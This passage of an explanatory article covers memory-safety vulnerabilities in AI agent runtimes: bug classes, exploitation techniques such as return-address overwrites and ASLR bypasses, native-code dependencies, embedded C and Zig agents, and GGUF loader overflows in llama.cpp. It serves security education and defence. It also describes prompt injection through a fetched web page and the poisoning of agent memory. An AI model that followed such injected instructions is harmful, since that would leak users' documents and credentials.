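# Memory-safety vulnerabilities in AI agent frameworks and runtimes

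## What are memory-safety bugs, and what is an agent runtime?

A memory-safety bug is a programming error that lets a program read, write or release memory in ways its developers did not intend. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, where the model requests actions, such as fetching a web page or editing a file, and receives the results. The agent runtime is the software that runs this loop. It calls the model, carries out the actions, and holds the agent's state and credentials.

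Memory-safety bugs matter in agent runtimes because a runtime spends much of its time processing data that strangers wrote, such as web pages, attachments, images and downloaded models. Most agent developers work in Python or TypeScript, which prevent invalid memory access by default. But those languages rely on a good deal of native code (code compiled to machine instructions, usually from C or C++), and C and C++ leave memory checks to the programmer. A malformed file that triggers a bug in this code may only crash the agent, but in a bad case it gives the file's author control of a process that can run commands and holds the user's passwords.

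### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses an everyday example in which a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The paper follows this task through the kind of agent that people install on their own computers.

The user's message first passes through a gateway, which checks that the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The runtime then gathers what the model needs: the conversation so far, the user's preferences, notes from earlier sessions (in this example, where the user lives), and descriptions of the available tools, including a weather service and a spreadsheet writer. It joins all this into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.

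The model can only produce text in reply. If it needs something done, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the format that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses. In that format a request for the forecast would look roughly like this:

```json
{ "type": "function_call",
  "name": "get_forecast",
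  "arguments": "{\"latitude\": 52.5, \"longitude\": 13.4}",
  "call_id": "call_1" }
```

The runtime has to parse this text before it can act on it, and then parse the arguments separately, because they are themselves JSON (a text notation for structured data) packed inside a string. It then finds the function with that name, runs it, and appends the output to the prompt under the same identifier. The model receives the whole prompt again, now including the forecast, and writes a second tool call to fill in the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model returns an ordinary message for the user or the agent reaches its step limit. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back, and the output of each one goes into the prompt.

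The runtime opens files and network connections with whatever permissions it has; the model never opens them itself. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a local agent's runtime into seven parts: a prompt builder, a parser, a dispatcher that picks and runs tools, a loader for add-on skills, a component that writes the agent's notes, a network client and a permission gate. In the agents the paper describes, such as the open-source program OpenClaw, all of these parts run with the full privileges of the user who started the program, and nothing inside the runtime would contain a fault in one of them. With an orchestration framework, which is a library for building agents, the developer who imports it decides what privileges the finished program gets.

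Now suppose the web page with the forecast also contains an instruction to send the user's documents to some address. The runtime appends the page to the prompt, and the model may follow the instruction. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in an agent's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because a prompt mixes data and instructions in the same text, and current models cannot reliably separate them, as Pirch and colleagues note. They suggest treating the model the way an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email. On this view, the runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has to enforce its rules even when the user has been tricked.

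A memory bug is a failure in the runtime's own code, such as the parser, the dispatcher or the network client, whereas a prompt injection can succeed even when all of that code works as its programmers intended.

### Stack, heap and buffers

A running program addresses memory as a long row of numbered bytes. The operating system gives each process (each running program) its own row, so a text editor cannot read a password manager's memory. Within a process, memory is normally not separated this way. If an agent decodes images, parses JSON and keeps an access key in the same process, any native code in that process can address the images, the JSON and the key.

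Programs use two main regions of this memory. The stack holds the working data of running functions. Each function call adds a frame, which holds the function's local variables and a return address, the location where the processor continues when the function finishes. The heap holds data whose size or lifetime the programmer cannot fix in advance, such as a downloaded page. A C program reserves a block of heap memory with the function `malloc` and releases it with `free`. The allocator, the code that implements these two functions, keeps records of the blocks in use, often right beside the blocks.

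A buffer is a fixed-length stretch of memory set aside for data. A Python list stores its length, and the interpreter checks every index against that length and raises an error if the index is out of range. In C, a pointer to a buffer is just an address. The program stores the length separately, if at all, and checks an index against it only where the programmer wrote that check.

C also leaves the programmer to track when to release a block of memory, whether another part of the program still holds its address, and whether a calculated size fits the type that stores it. *Software Memory Safety*, a guide from the US National Security Agency, gives memory leaks as one result of carelessness here. In a leak, the program keeps allocating memory without releasing it and may eventually run out. Such leaks are more a nuisance than a danger. Invalid accesses are worse because C does not define what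 happens after one. The program may stop, or it may run for hours with damaged data, so a mistake can go unnoticed in widely used code for years.

### The classes of memory bug

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) divides memory-safety bugs into spatial errors, where a program accesses the wrong place in memory, and temporal errors, where it accesses memory at the wrong time. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaw types maintained by the non-profit MITRE, gives more detailed definitions.

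An out-of-bounds write is the basic spatial error. MITRE's *CWE-787* defines it as writing past the end of the intended buffer or before its beginning, and illustrates it with an array that has room for three numbers and receives four. C counts from zero, so the last valid position is 2:

```c
int id[3];       /* room for positions 0, 1 and 2 */
id[3] = 456;     /* lands in whatever comes next   */
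```

In real code, the excess usually comes from input that is longer than the programmer expected. One of MITRE's examples allots 64 bytes for a hostname, then copies in whatever name the network returns without checking its length.

An out-of-bounds read is the same error with a read in place of the write. Half a check is enough to cause one. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-125*, a function verifies that an index is below the length of the array but forgets that an index can be negative:

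```c
if (index < len)             /* true for -1 as well       */
    value = array[index];    /* reads before the beginning */
```

A use-after-free is a temporal error. The program releases a block but keeps the old address and later uses it. By then the allocator may have given the same memory to another part of the program, so that, as MITRE's *CWE-416* puts it, the memory now "belongs" to other code. The mistake often hides in the handling of errors, where one part of a function cleans up and another part does not know it:

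```c
free(msg);                   /* something failed: clean up */
log_error("aborted", msg);   /* msg still holds the address */
```

MITRE treats a use-after-free as the consequence of an earlier mistake. For example, two threads may run in an unexpected order, or it may be unclear which part of a program should free a block of memory.

The same confusion produces a double free, in which the program releases one block twice:

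```c
if (failed) free(ptr);
free(ptr);                   /* second time, if failed is true */
```

Freeing a block twice can corrupt the allocator's records, even if the program never reads or writes the block after freeing it. According to MITRE's *CWE-415*, a corrupted allocator may crash the program, or it may later return the same address for two separate, valid requests. Two parts of the program then overwrite each other's data.

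Integer overflow is an error of arithmetic, and becomes a memory bug only through what the program does with the result. A 32-bit unsigned integer holds values from 0 to 2³² − 1, and a larger result wraps round to a small one. MITRE's *CWE-190* takes its classic example from version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. The program read a count from the network and multiplied it by 4, the size of one entry, to find out how much memory to request. With a count of 1,073,741,824, which is 2³⁰, the product is 2³², and that wraps to 0:

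```c
size = count * 4;            /* 2^30 * 4 wraps round to 0   */
list = malloc(size);         /* a buffer of no length at all */
```

The loop that followed still wrote one entry for every item in the original count, so the wrong product caused an out-of-bounds write on the heap. This mistake is easy to make with many file formats, because a file often starts with an item count or an image's width and height, and the program multiplies those numbers to size a buffer.

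### From a stray write to control of the program

The effect of an out-of-bounds write depends on what is stored next to the buffer. If a program copies 200 bytes of input into a 64-byte buffer, the first 64 bytes fill the buffer and the other 136 overwrite the memory after it.

If the write reaches an address the process may not write to, the processor raises a fault and the operating system ends the process. An agent loses its session, and a server that handles many agents goes down for all of them. An attacker who can resend the input can keep the service down.

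If the neighbouring bytes belong to another variable, the program continues with a wrong value. If that variable records whether the user has approved an action, the program can skip asking for approval. If it holds the length of another buffer, the program can make a second invalid access larger than the first. The attacker doesn't need to run any foreign code, because the program's own instructions cause the harm by using data the attacker chose.

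If the neighbouring bytes hold the address of code, an attacker who overwrites them may gain control of execution. The traditional target is the return address on the stack, which tells the processor where to continue when a function finishes. If the input replaces that address, the attacker chooses which instruction runs next. The heap also holds code addresses, since C++ objects often carry pointers to their functions. MITRE describes how a use-after-free can let an attacker overwrite one of these pointers once the released memory has gone to a new object. In either case, the attacker's instructions then run with all the permissions of the process.

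To exploit an overflow this way, an attacker has to control the bytes that spill over, something useful has to be within reach of them, and the program has to keep running until it uses the altered value. Many memory bugs never lead to anything worse than a crash. According to the NSA guide, even memory errors that nobody can exploit may produce wrong results and crashes that look random.

A stray read can leak data, though it changes nothing in memory. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. One computer could send another a short message, state its length, and ask for the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so if it was larger than the message, the reply also included whatever came after the message in memory. According to MITRE, this could include private cryptographic keys. For such an attack to work,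 the leaked bytes have to reach the attacker through a reply, a log or an output file. In an agent's process, the neighbouring memory might hold an access key or part of another user's conversation.

### What the operating system does about it

Compilers, processors and operating systems have three standard protections against these attacks. They make it harder for an attacker to use a bug to take control of the program, but they don't remove the bug.

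A stack canary is an unpredictable value that the compiler places between a function's local buffers and its return address. The program checks the value just before the function returns. An overflow that writes along the stack to the return address also overwrites the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. The canary doesn't protect the heap, and it doesn't detect a write that goes directly to the return address. The check also comes too late if the overflow changed a neighbouring variable that the function has already used. An attacker who can read the canary through another bug can write the same value back, so the check passes. Even when the canary detects an overflow, MITRE notes, the program typically exits, which is still a denial of service.

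Non-executable memory, also called data execution prevention, marks each region of memory as either data or code, and the processor does not run instructions from a data region. This stops the oldest form of attack, in which the input contained machine code and the altered return address pointed to it. It doesn't stop an attacker from redirecting execution to code already in the program, and a large program contains enough instructions to build almost any behaviour out of fragments. It also doesn't stop attacks that only alter data. Programs that generate machine code as they run need exceptions to the rule.

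Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places code and data at unpredictable addresses each time a program starts. This makes it harder for an attacker to reuse existing code, because they no longer know where a given function is. The protection depends on keeping those addresses secret, and because a library moves as one piece, a single leaked address from inside it reveals the location of everything else in it. An out-of-bounds read can leak such an address, and MITRE lists bypassing ASLR among the common consequences of these reads. Even a small leak can therefore matter, because combining it with a separate out-of-bounds write can turn an attack that would only crash the program into one that works.

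*SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, concluded from real exploits that attackers could defeat every protection then in general use. Newer processors offer protections that postdate the survey, but MITRE still rates all three of these measures as defence in depth, meaning useful layers that nobody should rely on alone.

Pirch and colleagues compare prompt injection to the problem that non-executable memory addresses. Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, and for years attackers exploited this by getting data to run as code. Hardware designers eventually separated the two by having the processor check whether a region of memory is marked as executable. Filters against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data inside a prompt, but the model is not certain to obey any comparable mark on a sentence.

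### Flaws that resemble memory corruption

Memory corruption is the damage that invalid writes do. Several other flaws in agents have equally serious consequences, and reports of agent vulnerabilities often mention them alongside memory corruption, but they have different causes and fixes.

Command injection happens when a program builds a command for the system's shell by pasting text together. In the weather example, the model might supply a file name for the spreadsheet, and the runtime might insert it into a command line. If the name contains shell punctuation, it can end the intended command and start another. The program never reads or writes outside a buffer, so rewriting the runtime in another language would not fix the bug. The fix is to pass the name as a separate argument that the shell never interprets.

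Unsafe deserialization is a flaw in how a program rebuilds objects from a stored file. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, let a file specify functions for the program to call while loading it, so loading an untrusted file can run an attacker's code. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that unpickles a skill from a public marketplace. Python's memory checks don't prevent this, because the loader is working as designed. The usual fix is to use a format that can only hold data. That format still needs a parser, and if the parser is written in C, a memory bug in it can also let an attacker run code.

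Poisoning an agent's memory is unrelated to memory corruption. An agent's memory here means the notes it keeps between sessions, and poisoning it means getting a false or malicious note into them. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep their notes in ordinary text files, with lasting lessons stored separately from daily observations. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes a variant in which an assistant stores a fabricated memory about its user, which lies dormant and then influences later sessions. The file is still well formed and no pointer is invalid, so the defences deal with content. Pirch and colleagues recommend recording where each note came from and cleaning notes before the agent stores them. Restarting the agent clears a corrupted heap but does not remove a poisoned note.

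The distinction affects the choice of remedy. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), issued with the NSA, calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory bugs. Pirch and colleagues recommend such languages for the core of a runtime, but add that the languages do not prevent prompt injection, malicious skills, or bad authorization decisions.

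### CVE records and severity scores

A reported vulnerability in a product normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public catalogue entry with a description, often a severity score, and a number that identifies that one flaw in that product. The record usually also cites a CWE number, which identifies the type of flaw. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has a July 2026 entry for CVE-2026-9080, a flaw in libcurl, a C library that many programs use to transfer data over networks. If a program calls libcurl's pause function from inside one of its callbacks at a certain moment, libcurl frees a structure and immediately afterwards stores a flag through the old pointer. The entry gives the type as CWE-416, use-after-free.

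The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. It combines ratings of whether an attacker can strike over the network, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw with the worst rating on all of these, and with effects beyond the vulnerable component, gets a 10.

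A severity score describes how bad one flaw could be under stated assumptions. It does not measure how likely an attack is or identify the flaw's cause. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 CVE records for OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, 5 of them critical and 41 high. One has to read the descriptions and CWE numbers to tell whether any of these are memory bugs.

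## Which parts of an agent are written in memory-unsafe languages?

Popular orchestration frameworks are mostly written in Python and TypeScript, so an agent's memory-unsafe code is usually in the software beneath them. LangChain, one of the earliest, began as a Python library, and *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025) describes LangChain4j, which brings the same approach to Java.

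Finished agents, like frameworks, are mostly written in memory-safe languages. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming work. Five are written in Python, five (including Claude Code and OpenClaw) are in TypeScript, and OpenAI's Codex is about 1.1 million lines of Rust. None of the eleven imports a general-purpose framework such as LangChain, so the developers of agents and frameworks chose memory-safe languages separately.

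### From the framework to the kernel

These programs still need a runtime to run them and libraries to open files and network connections. The table lists the usual layers, starting with the code an agent developer sees.

| Layer | Its job in an agent | Examples and their main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration framework | Connects the model, tools and stored state | LangChain (Python, TypeScript), LangChain4j (Java) |
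| Language runtime | Executes the agent's own code | CPython (C), Node.js (C++, JavaScript), Bun (C++, and Zig until its 2026 move to Rust) |
| Inference engine | Loads the model and computes its output | llama.cpp (C++, C), vLLM (Python over C++ and CUDA) |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units a model reads | SentencePiece (C++), Hugging Face Tokenizers (Rust) |
| Tensor library | Does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers | PyTorch (Python over C++ and CUDA), ggml (C, C++) |
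| Grammar engine | Forces the model's output into a format such as JSON | XGrammar (C++), llguidance (Rust) |
| Media and document decoders | Turn files into pixels, sound or text | FFmpeg, libpng, libxml2, FreeType (all C) |
| Database | Stores notes, sessions and search indexes | SQLite, PostgreSQL (both C) |
| Browser | Opens web pages for the agent | Chromium (C++) |
| Sandbox | Limits what a tool can reach | Bubblewrap (C), gVisor (Go), Firecracker (Rust) |
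| Kernel | Controls files, memory and devices | Linux (C, with a little Rust) |

CUDA is Nvidia's extension of C++ for programming graphics chips, and it checks memory access no more than C++ does.

Few agents run all these layers on one machine. If an agent calls a hosted model, the inference engine, tensor library and grammar engine run on the provider's servers, and the user's computer never opens a model file. Running a model locally puts those layers on the user's machine, along with the flaws in their model loaders. Some tokenizers and grammar engines are now written in Rust, but the widely used decoders, databases and browsers, which process untrusted data, are still mostly written in C and C++.

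Much of a Python library's code can be native. Native code makes up 23% of SciPy, 38% of NumPy, 42% of PyTorch and 57% of TensorFlow, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications* (Yang and Cai, 2026). These libraries are used for scientific computing and machine learning, where the heavy arithmetic is too slow in plain Python. CPython, the standard Python interpreter, is written in C, so even a script that imports nothing depends on native code.

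Developers often don't know which native libraries they ship. A Python package can carry its own copy of a C library, a practice called vendoring, so that it works on any machine. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages, about 2%, vendor such libraries. But other packages depend on those directly or indirectly, so the vendored copies affect 28% of Python's public package index.

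Their example is a package called scppin, which depends on the graph library igraph. The igraph installer includes a copy of libxml2 from an old Red Hat system, and that copy has a known flaw. A user who installs scppin on an up-to-date Debian machine still gets the flawed copy, and Debian's updates to libxml2 don't replace it. The researchers traced ten known flaws through the package index and found 39 packages that still shipped a vulnerable library. Another 312 had code that could reach one of the vulnerable functions.

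JavaScript agents also depend on C and C++ code. Claude Code and OpenCode run on Bun, a JavaScript runtime. Its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by Bun's creator (Sumner, 2026). About a fifth of Bun's code is C++, and it embeds several C and C++ libraries, including JavaScriptCore (the engine that runs scripts in Safari), the encryption library BoringSSL and the database SQLite.

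Codex is a Rust program that also contains C++. Barbaste and colleagues report that it can run the model's tool calls as JavaScript in V8, Google's C++ engine, so model-written text goes into a large native program. Several coding agents also search source code with tree-sitter, a parsing library written in C. An agent that opens a stranger's repository may therefore pass the files to a C parser before the model reads any of them.

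### The foreign-function boundary

A foreign function interface (FFI) lets code in one language call functions in another. Python has several for calling C, including ctypes, cffi and Cython. The two languages store data differently, so the caller usually passes only a data block's starting address and length. C has no way to check whether the length is right.

Suppose an agent has a thousand audio samples in a NumPy array and asks a C function for the loudest:

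```c
/* s: first sample, n: how many samples to examine */
float loudest(const float *s, size_t n);
```

```python
samples = np.zeros(1000, dtype=np.float32)   # 1000 samples, 4000 bytes
samples[1000]                                # Python raises IndexError

p = ffi.from_buffer("float[]", samples)
lib.loudest(p, samples.size)                 # passes 1000: correct
lib.loudest(p, samples.nbytes)               # passes 4000: too many
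```

The last line passes the number of bytes instead of the number of samples. Both are integers, so Python raises no error. The C function then reads 4,000 samples of four bytes each, going 12,000 bytes past the end of the array. The program may crash, but more likely the function returns a plausible number and nobody notices the mistake.

A length can also become wrong after the native code checks it. Bun had bugs of this kind in two functions that copy and fill buffers. The native code read a buffer's size and then converted the remaining arguments to numbers. In JavaScript, that conversion can run a function supplied by the caller, and that function could shrink or detach the buffer. The native code then kept using the old size. Sumner lists the result as a crash and an out-of-bounds read.

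The boundary also makes it harder to free memory at the right time. CPython counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. CPython updates the count automatically for Python code, but a C extension has to do much of this explicitly. If the extension fails to add a reference, Python may free an object that the C code still uses, which is a use-after-free. If it fails to remove one, the object leaks.

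Yang and Cai randomly sampled 216 bugs from fixes to the C code of Python projects on GitHub and traced 29% of them to memory-safety violations. Misused reference counts were the most common of these violations, at 38%, followed by null pointers (addresses that point to nothing), at 32%. Logic errors, wrong data types and other faults made up the rest of the sample. These were ordinary bugs, and the study did not test whether they were exploitable, so the figures show where C extensions tend to go wrong but are only weak evidence of how often an attacker could benefit.

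In Rust, a call into C normally has to be in an unsafe block, where the programmer is responsible for some of what the compiler usually checks, because C code may not follow Rust's rules (*Friend or Foe Inside?*, 2023). The block marks the call, but the call can cause damage elsewhere in the program. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (2023) gives the example of a Rust program that passes a C function the address of a vector, a growable list, with room for ten items. The C function shares the program's memory, so it can read past the end of the list or change the vector's record of its own capacity from 10 to 15. Later, ordinary Rust code relies on the wrong capacity and overflows the buffer, on a line that the compiler accepted as safe.

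Most of the Rust developers in *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) called foreign functions, usually written in C or C++. Few deliberately avoided converting raw pointers from foreign code into references that Rust treats as safe.

### Agents written in C and Zig

In a few agents, even the top layer is written in a memory-unsafe language. Most of these agents run on microcontrollers, cheap chips that combine a processor with a small amount of memory and usually control appliances or sensors. The model is far too large for such a chip, so the agent calls a hosted one over Wi-Fi. The chip runs the agent's loop, stores its notes and executes its tools.

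zclaw is a C program for the ESP32, a family of chips from the Chinese company Espressif. Its developer set a limit of 888 KiB for the whole firmware, and the default build comes to about 833 KiB. A user can ask it over Telegram to switch a pin on the board at a certain hour, or to remember something across reboots. Adding a new built-in tool means writing a C function and registering it, so there is no safer language between the model's arguments and the code that handles them.

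The agent's own logic takes up 38 KiB of that firmware, or 4.6%. Networking is 44%, encryption is 16%, and drivers and other system code are 24%. Certificates make up most of the rest. Nearly all of this system code is C from Espressif's development kit, ESP-IDF, and its libraries. If the developer rewrote zclaw's logic in Rust, the code that receives packets from the network would not change.

MimiClaw is another agent written in C, for the larger ESP32-S3. According to its README, as reproduced on the *MimiClaw* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, it needs a board with 16 MB of flash storage and 8 MB of additional memory, and draws half a watt. The README gives no firmware size, but MimicLaw, a third-party guide, lists two firmware slots of 2 MB each, so the firmware can be at most 2 MB. Besides Telegram, MimiClaw accepts WebSocket connections from the local network. Seeed-Projects'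 *ESPClaw* is also pure C and fits 20 tools onto a $2 chip without the additional memory.

In April 2026 the chip's manufacturer released its own agent framework, according to CNX Software's *Espressif Systems ESP-Claw framework builds local AI agents for ESP32 devices* (2026). Espressif's *ESP-Claw* reimplements OpenClaw's ideas in C. Users describe in a chat what the device should do, and the device can load new behaviour as scripts in Lua, a small language whose standard interpreter is also written in C. ESP-Claw's *Project architecture* lists web search and a client for outside tool servers among the framework's components, so text from strangers also reaches these chips.

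C is the obvious choice on this hardware. Node.js is too large to fit, and ESP-IDF provides C functions for the radio, pins and timers. Rust also runs on ESP32 chips, but a Rust program has to call C functions to use much of the same hardware.

NullClaw is a Zig program, and its authors had more freedom, since it also runs on ordinary computers. Zig is a newer language that gives C's control over memory with fewer traps. The project's README, of which Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy from spring 2026, praises Zig for producing a tiny program with no garbage collector and no runtime to install alongside it. It backs this with a comparison, adjusted by calculation to a slow 0.8 GHz processor:

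| Agent | Language | Memory | Start-up | Program size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | over 1 GB | over 500 s | about 28 MB |
| NanoBot | Python | over 100 MB | over 30 s | scripts only |
| PicoClaw | Go | under 10 MB | under 1 s | about 8 MB |
| ZeroClaw | Rust | under 5 MB | under 10 ms | about 8.8 MB |
| NullClaw | Zig | about 1 MB | under 8 ms | 678 KB |

These figures come from a competitor, so they need some caution. The README's commands for repeating the test on NullClaw only print its help text and status, so they measure a program that hasn't started a conversation. *Lightweight Variants*, a guide to small agents, puts PicoClaw's memory use at 10 to 20 MB.

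Even if the table is accurate, it supports Zig less than it seems to. Most of the saving comes from not needing an interpreter, and Go and Rust don't need one either. ZeroClaw's startup time is within a few milliseconds of NullClaw's. The remaining difference is size, with NullClaw about 13 times smaller. That could decide the choice on a chip with a 2 MB firmware slot, but probably not on a laptop or even a Raspberry Pi.

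Most users of small agents have chosen ones written in memory-safe languages. *Lightweight Variants* lists twelve small agents as of October 2026, and only NullClaw and MimiClaw use Zig or C. They have about 8,100 and 5,800 GitHub stars, compared with 33,000 for ZeroClaw and 49,100 for the Python agent Nanobot.

### What Zig checks, and when

A Zig program normally refers to a buffer through a slice, which holds the buffer's address and length, so the compiler can add a bounds check to every index. It can also add checks for integer overflow and null values. The build mode, which the developer picks when compiling, determines whether these checks are included.

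Zig's *Overview* describes four modes. Debug and ReleaseSafe include the checks, and a program that fails one stops at once. ReleaseFast and ReleaseSmall leave them out to gain speed or save space. The multiplication from the old OpenSSH flaw shows the difference:

```zig
fn tableSize(count: u32) u32 {
    return count * 4;   // count = 2^30
}                       // Debug, ReleaseSafe: the program stops
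                        // ReleaseFast, ReleaseSmall: undefined
```

A developer can also turn the checks off for one section of an otherwise checked program. zig.guide's *Build Modes* recommends keeping them on during development, despite a small loss of speed. With the checks off, integer overflow, out-of-bounds access and null dereferences all go unchecked, according to the third-party guide *compilation modes*.

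The instructions for building from source in NullClaw's README use ReleaseSmall, as do the builds behind the project's published figures. This mode omits bounds checks, so an out-of-bounds write behaves much as it would in C. The project's more than 5,300 tests should catch any overflow they trigger, because the test command sets no build mode, which in Zig normally means Debug, where the checks are on. The ReleaseSmall program has no such checks to catch an overflow caused by an input the tests didn't cover.

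No Zig build mode reliably catches a use-after-free. Programmers must free memory themselves, and Zig's debugging allocator reports leaks and double frees only in programs that use it. Zig is not a fully safe language, according to an older version of the overview that is still online in Korean on Zig's website. Bun's team, for example, tested every change with a memory-error detector and shipped ReleaseSafe builds on Windows, yet one release in 2026 still fixed several use-after-free bugs and a double free. Sumner blames the combination of JavaScript's automatic memory management with Zig's manual memory management, which few other programs have to mix.

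### Missing protections on a microcontroller

An agent on a laptop runs on an operating system that provides ASLR and a separate memory space for each process. The ESP32-S3 has some protection of its own. According to Espressif's *Security Overview*, the start-up code by default marks data memory as readable and writable and instruction memory as readable and executable. A program that tries to write over its own instructions triggers a panic. These permissions do the same job as non-executable memory on a larger computer.

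The chip has no equivalent of ASLR in normal use. The build tools fix the address of every function when they produce the firmware, so every board with the same build has the same layout. If the agent is open source, an attacker can produce that build and look up the addresses, without having to leak one first.

Ordinary ESP32 firmware also has no separate processes. The network code, the JSON parser and the agent loop run as tasks in one shared memory, which also holds the Wi-Fi password, the Telegram token and the key for the model service. Encrypting the flash storage protects these secrets if someone steals the board, but the running program has to decrypt them to use them. A crash in any task can restart the whole device.

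Espressif's *ESP Privilege Separation Programming Guide* describes the company's framework for splitting firmware into two programs, a protected one with the operating system and network code and a restricted one for the application. The application has to request services through a fixed set of calls, and if it crashes, the protected program keeps running. The copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms lists the ESP32-S3 among the supported chips. For an agent like zclaw, however, the standard split would put the network and encryption code, which makes up most of the firmware and is the first to handle outside data, in the protected program.

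## How can a model file corrupt the program that loads it?

A model file consists almost entirely of weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, but it begins with a description of how they are arranged. The program that loads the file uses this description to work out how much memory to reserve and how many bytes to copy. If the description is false and the loader doesn't check it, the loader can read or write outside its buffers before the model produces any output.

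People and companies that run their own models usually download the files from a public site, where anyone can upload a model or a compressed copy of somebody else's.

### What a GGUF file holds

Many local models come as GGUF files. The llama.cpp project introduced this format in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats. A single file contains everything an inference engine needs to run the model. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts the parts in this order:

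| Part | What it contains | Numbers the loader depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The letters GGUF and a version number | How many tensors and metadata entries follow |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the model's architecture and author | Length of each string, number of items in each array |
| Tensor descriptions | Name and number type of each tensor | Number of dimensions, length of each dimension, offset of the data |
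| Tensor data | The weights | None |

A tensor is an array of numbers with one or more dimensions. The file gives each tensor's dimensions but not its size in bytes, so the loader has to calculate it. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at 4 bytes each needs 64 MiB. Most counts and lengths in the format are 64-bit integers, so even a small file can contain a count or length as large as 2⁶⁴ − 1.

The specification sets some limits, such as 64 bytes for a tensor's name and four dimensions for a tensor. But a malicious file can exceed them, so each loader has to enforce the limits itself.

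### Two flaws from 2024

In February 2024 Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published details of several ways to corrupt llama.cpp's memory with a GGUF file. One of them, which Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes, involved strings. The loader read a string's length from the file, reserved one byte more than that, and copied the string in. Simplified, the code was:

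```c
buf = calloc(n + 1, 1);     /* n is the length given in the file */
fread(buf, 1, n, file);     /* copies up to n bytes              */
```

If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value the field can hold, n + 1 wraps around to 0. The loader reserves almost no memory and then copies in the rest of the file. Talos ran llama.cpp with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program when it misuses memory, and the sanitizer detected the loader writing 23 bytes to a one-byte buffer.

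In the other flaw, the loader's array had room for four dimensions per tensor, but the loader took the number of dimensions from the file without checking it against that limit. According to Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), the loop that read the dimensions therefore continued past the end of the array, and each extra dimension overwrote another eight bytes with a value from the file.

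Both flaws could let an attacker run code, and Talos scored each 8.8 out of 10. The software company Databricks had found them independently. llama.cpp's developers released a patch on 29 January, the day Talos contacted them. A llama.cpp commit from about that time, *gguf : add input validation, prevent integer overflows*, added checks on the number of dimensions, the tensor type and the number of items.

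### The overflow in ggml_nbytes

Two years later, llama.cpp had another overflow of this kind in `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, dates the public record to 24 March 2026. An example with round numbers shows what went wrong. Suppose a file describes a tensor with 2⁶² + 2²⁰ elements of 4 bytes each:

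```
elements         2^62 + 2^20
bytes needed     4 * (2^62 + 2^20)  =  2^64 + 2^22
64-bit result    2^22  =  4,194,304 bytes  =  4 MiB
```

The tensor would need 2⁶⁴ bytes plus 4 MiB, which is more than 18 quintillion bytes. A 64-bit integer can't hold 2⁶⁴, so that part of the sum is lost and only 4 MiB remains. The loader checks this smaller size and accepts it. The tensor keeps its original dimensions, so code that later fills it element by element writes past the end of a 4 MiB buffer. The security company Intruder reproduces a similar example from the record, in which the result is 4 MB but the tensor needs exabytes.

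The real function, `ggml_nbytes` in llama.cpp's tensor library ggml, calculates the size from the length and stride stored for each dimension instead of using one multiplication. The stride is the distance in bytes from one entry to the next. For ordinary number types, the function starts with the size of one element and adds (length − 1) × stride for each dimension. If the example tensor has a single long dimension, the total is 4 + (2⁶² + 2²⁰ − 1) × 4, which equals the earlier total and also wraps to 4 MiB.

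llama.cpp did already have an overflow check on dimensions, but it applied to the number of elements, which had to stay below 2⁶³. The example passes this check with room to spare. The overflow only occurs when the function converts elements to bytes.

The developers fixed the flaw in build b7824. The usual way to prevent such an overflow is to divide the limit instead of multiplying the untrusted number:

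```c
if (n * 4 > available) reject();     /* n * 4 may already have wrapped */
if (n > available / 4) reject();     /* the division cannot overflow   */
```

The record lists code execution only as a possibility. A loop that tried to write all 2⁶² elements would soon reach memory the program isn't allowed to access, and the program would crash. To do more than crash it, an attacker would need the program to stop writing early or to use the damaged data before the crash. The flaw's score is 7.8, a point lower than the scores Talos gave, because the newer record classifies a malicious download as a local attack, while Talos classified it as an attack over the network. The other ratings, including those for harm, are the same.

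### Why the same error kept returning

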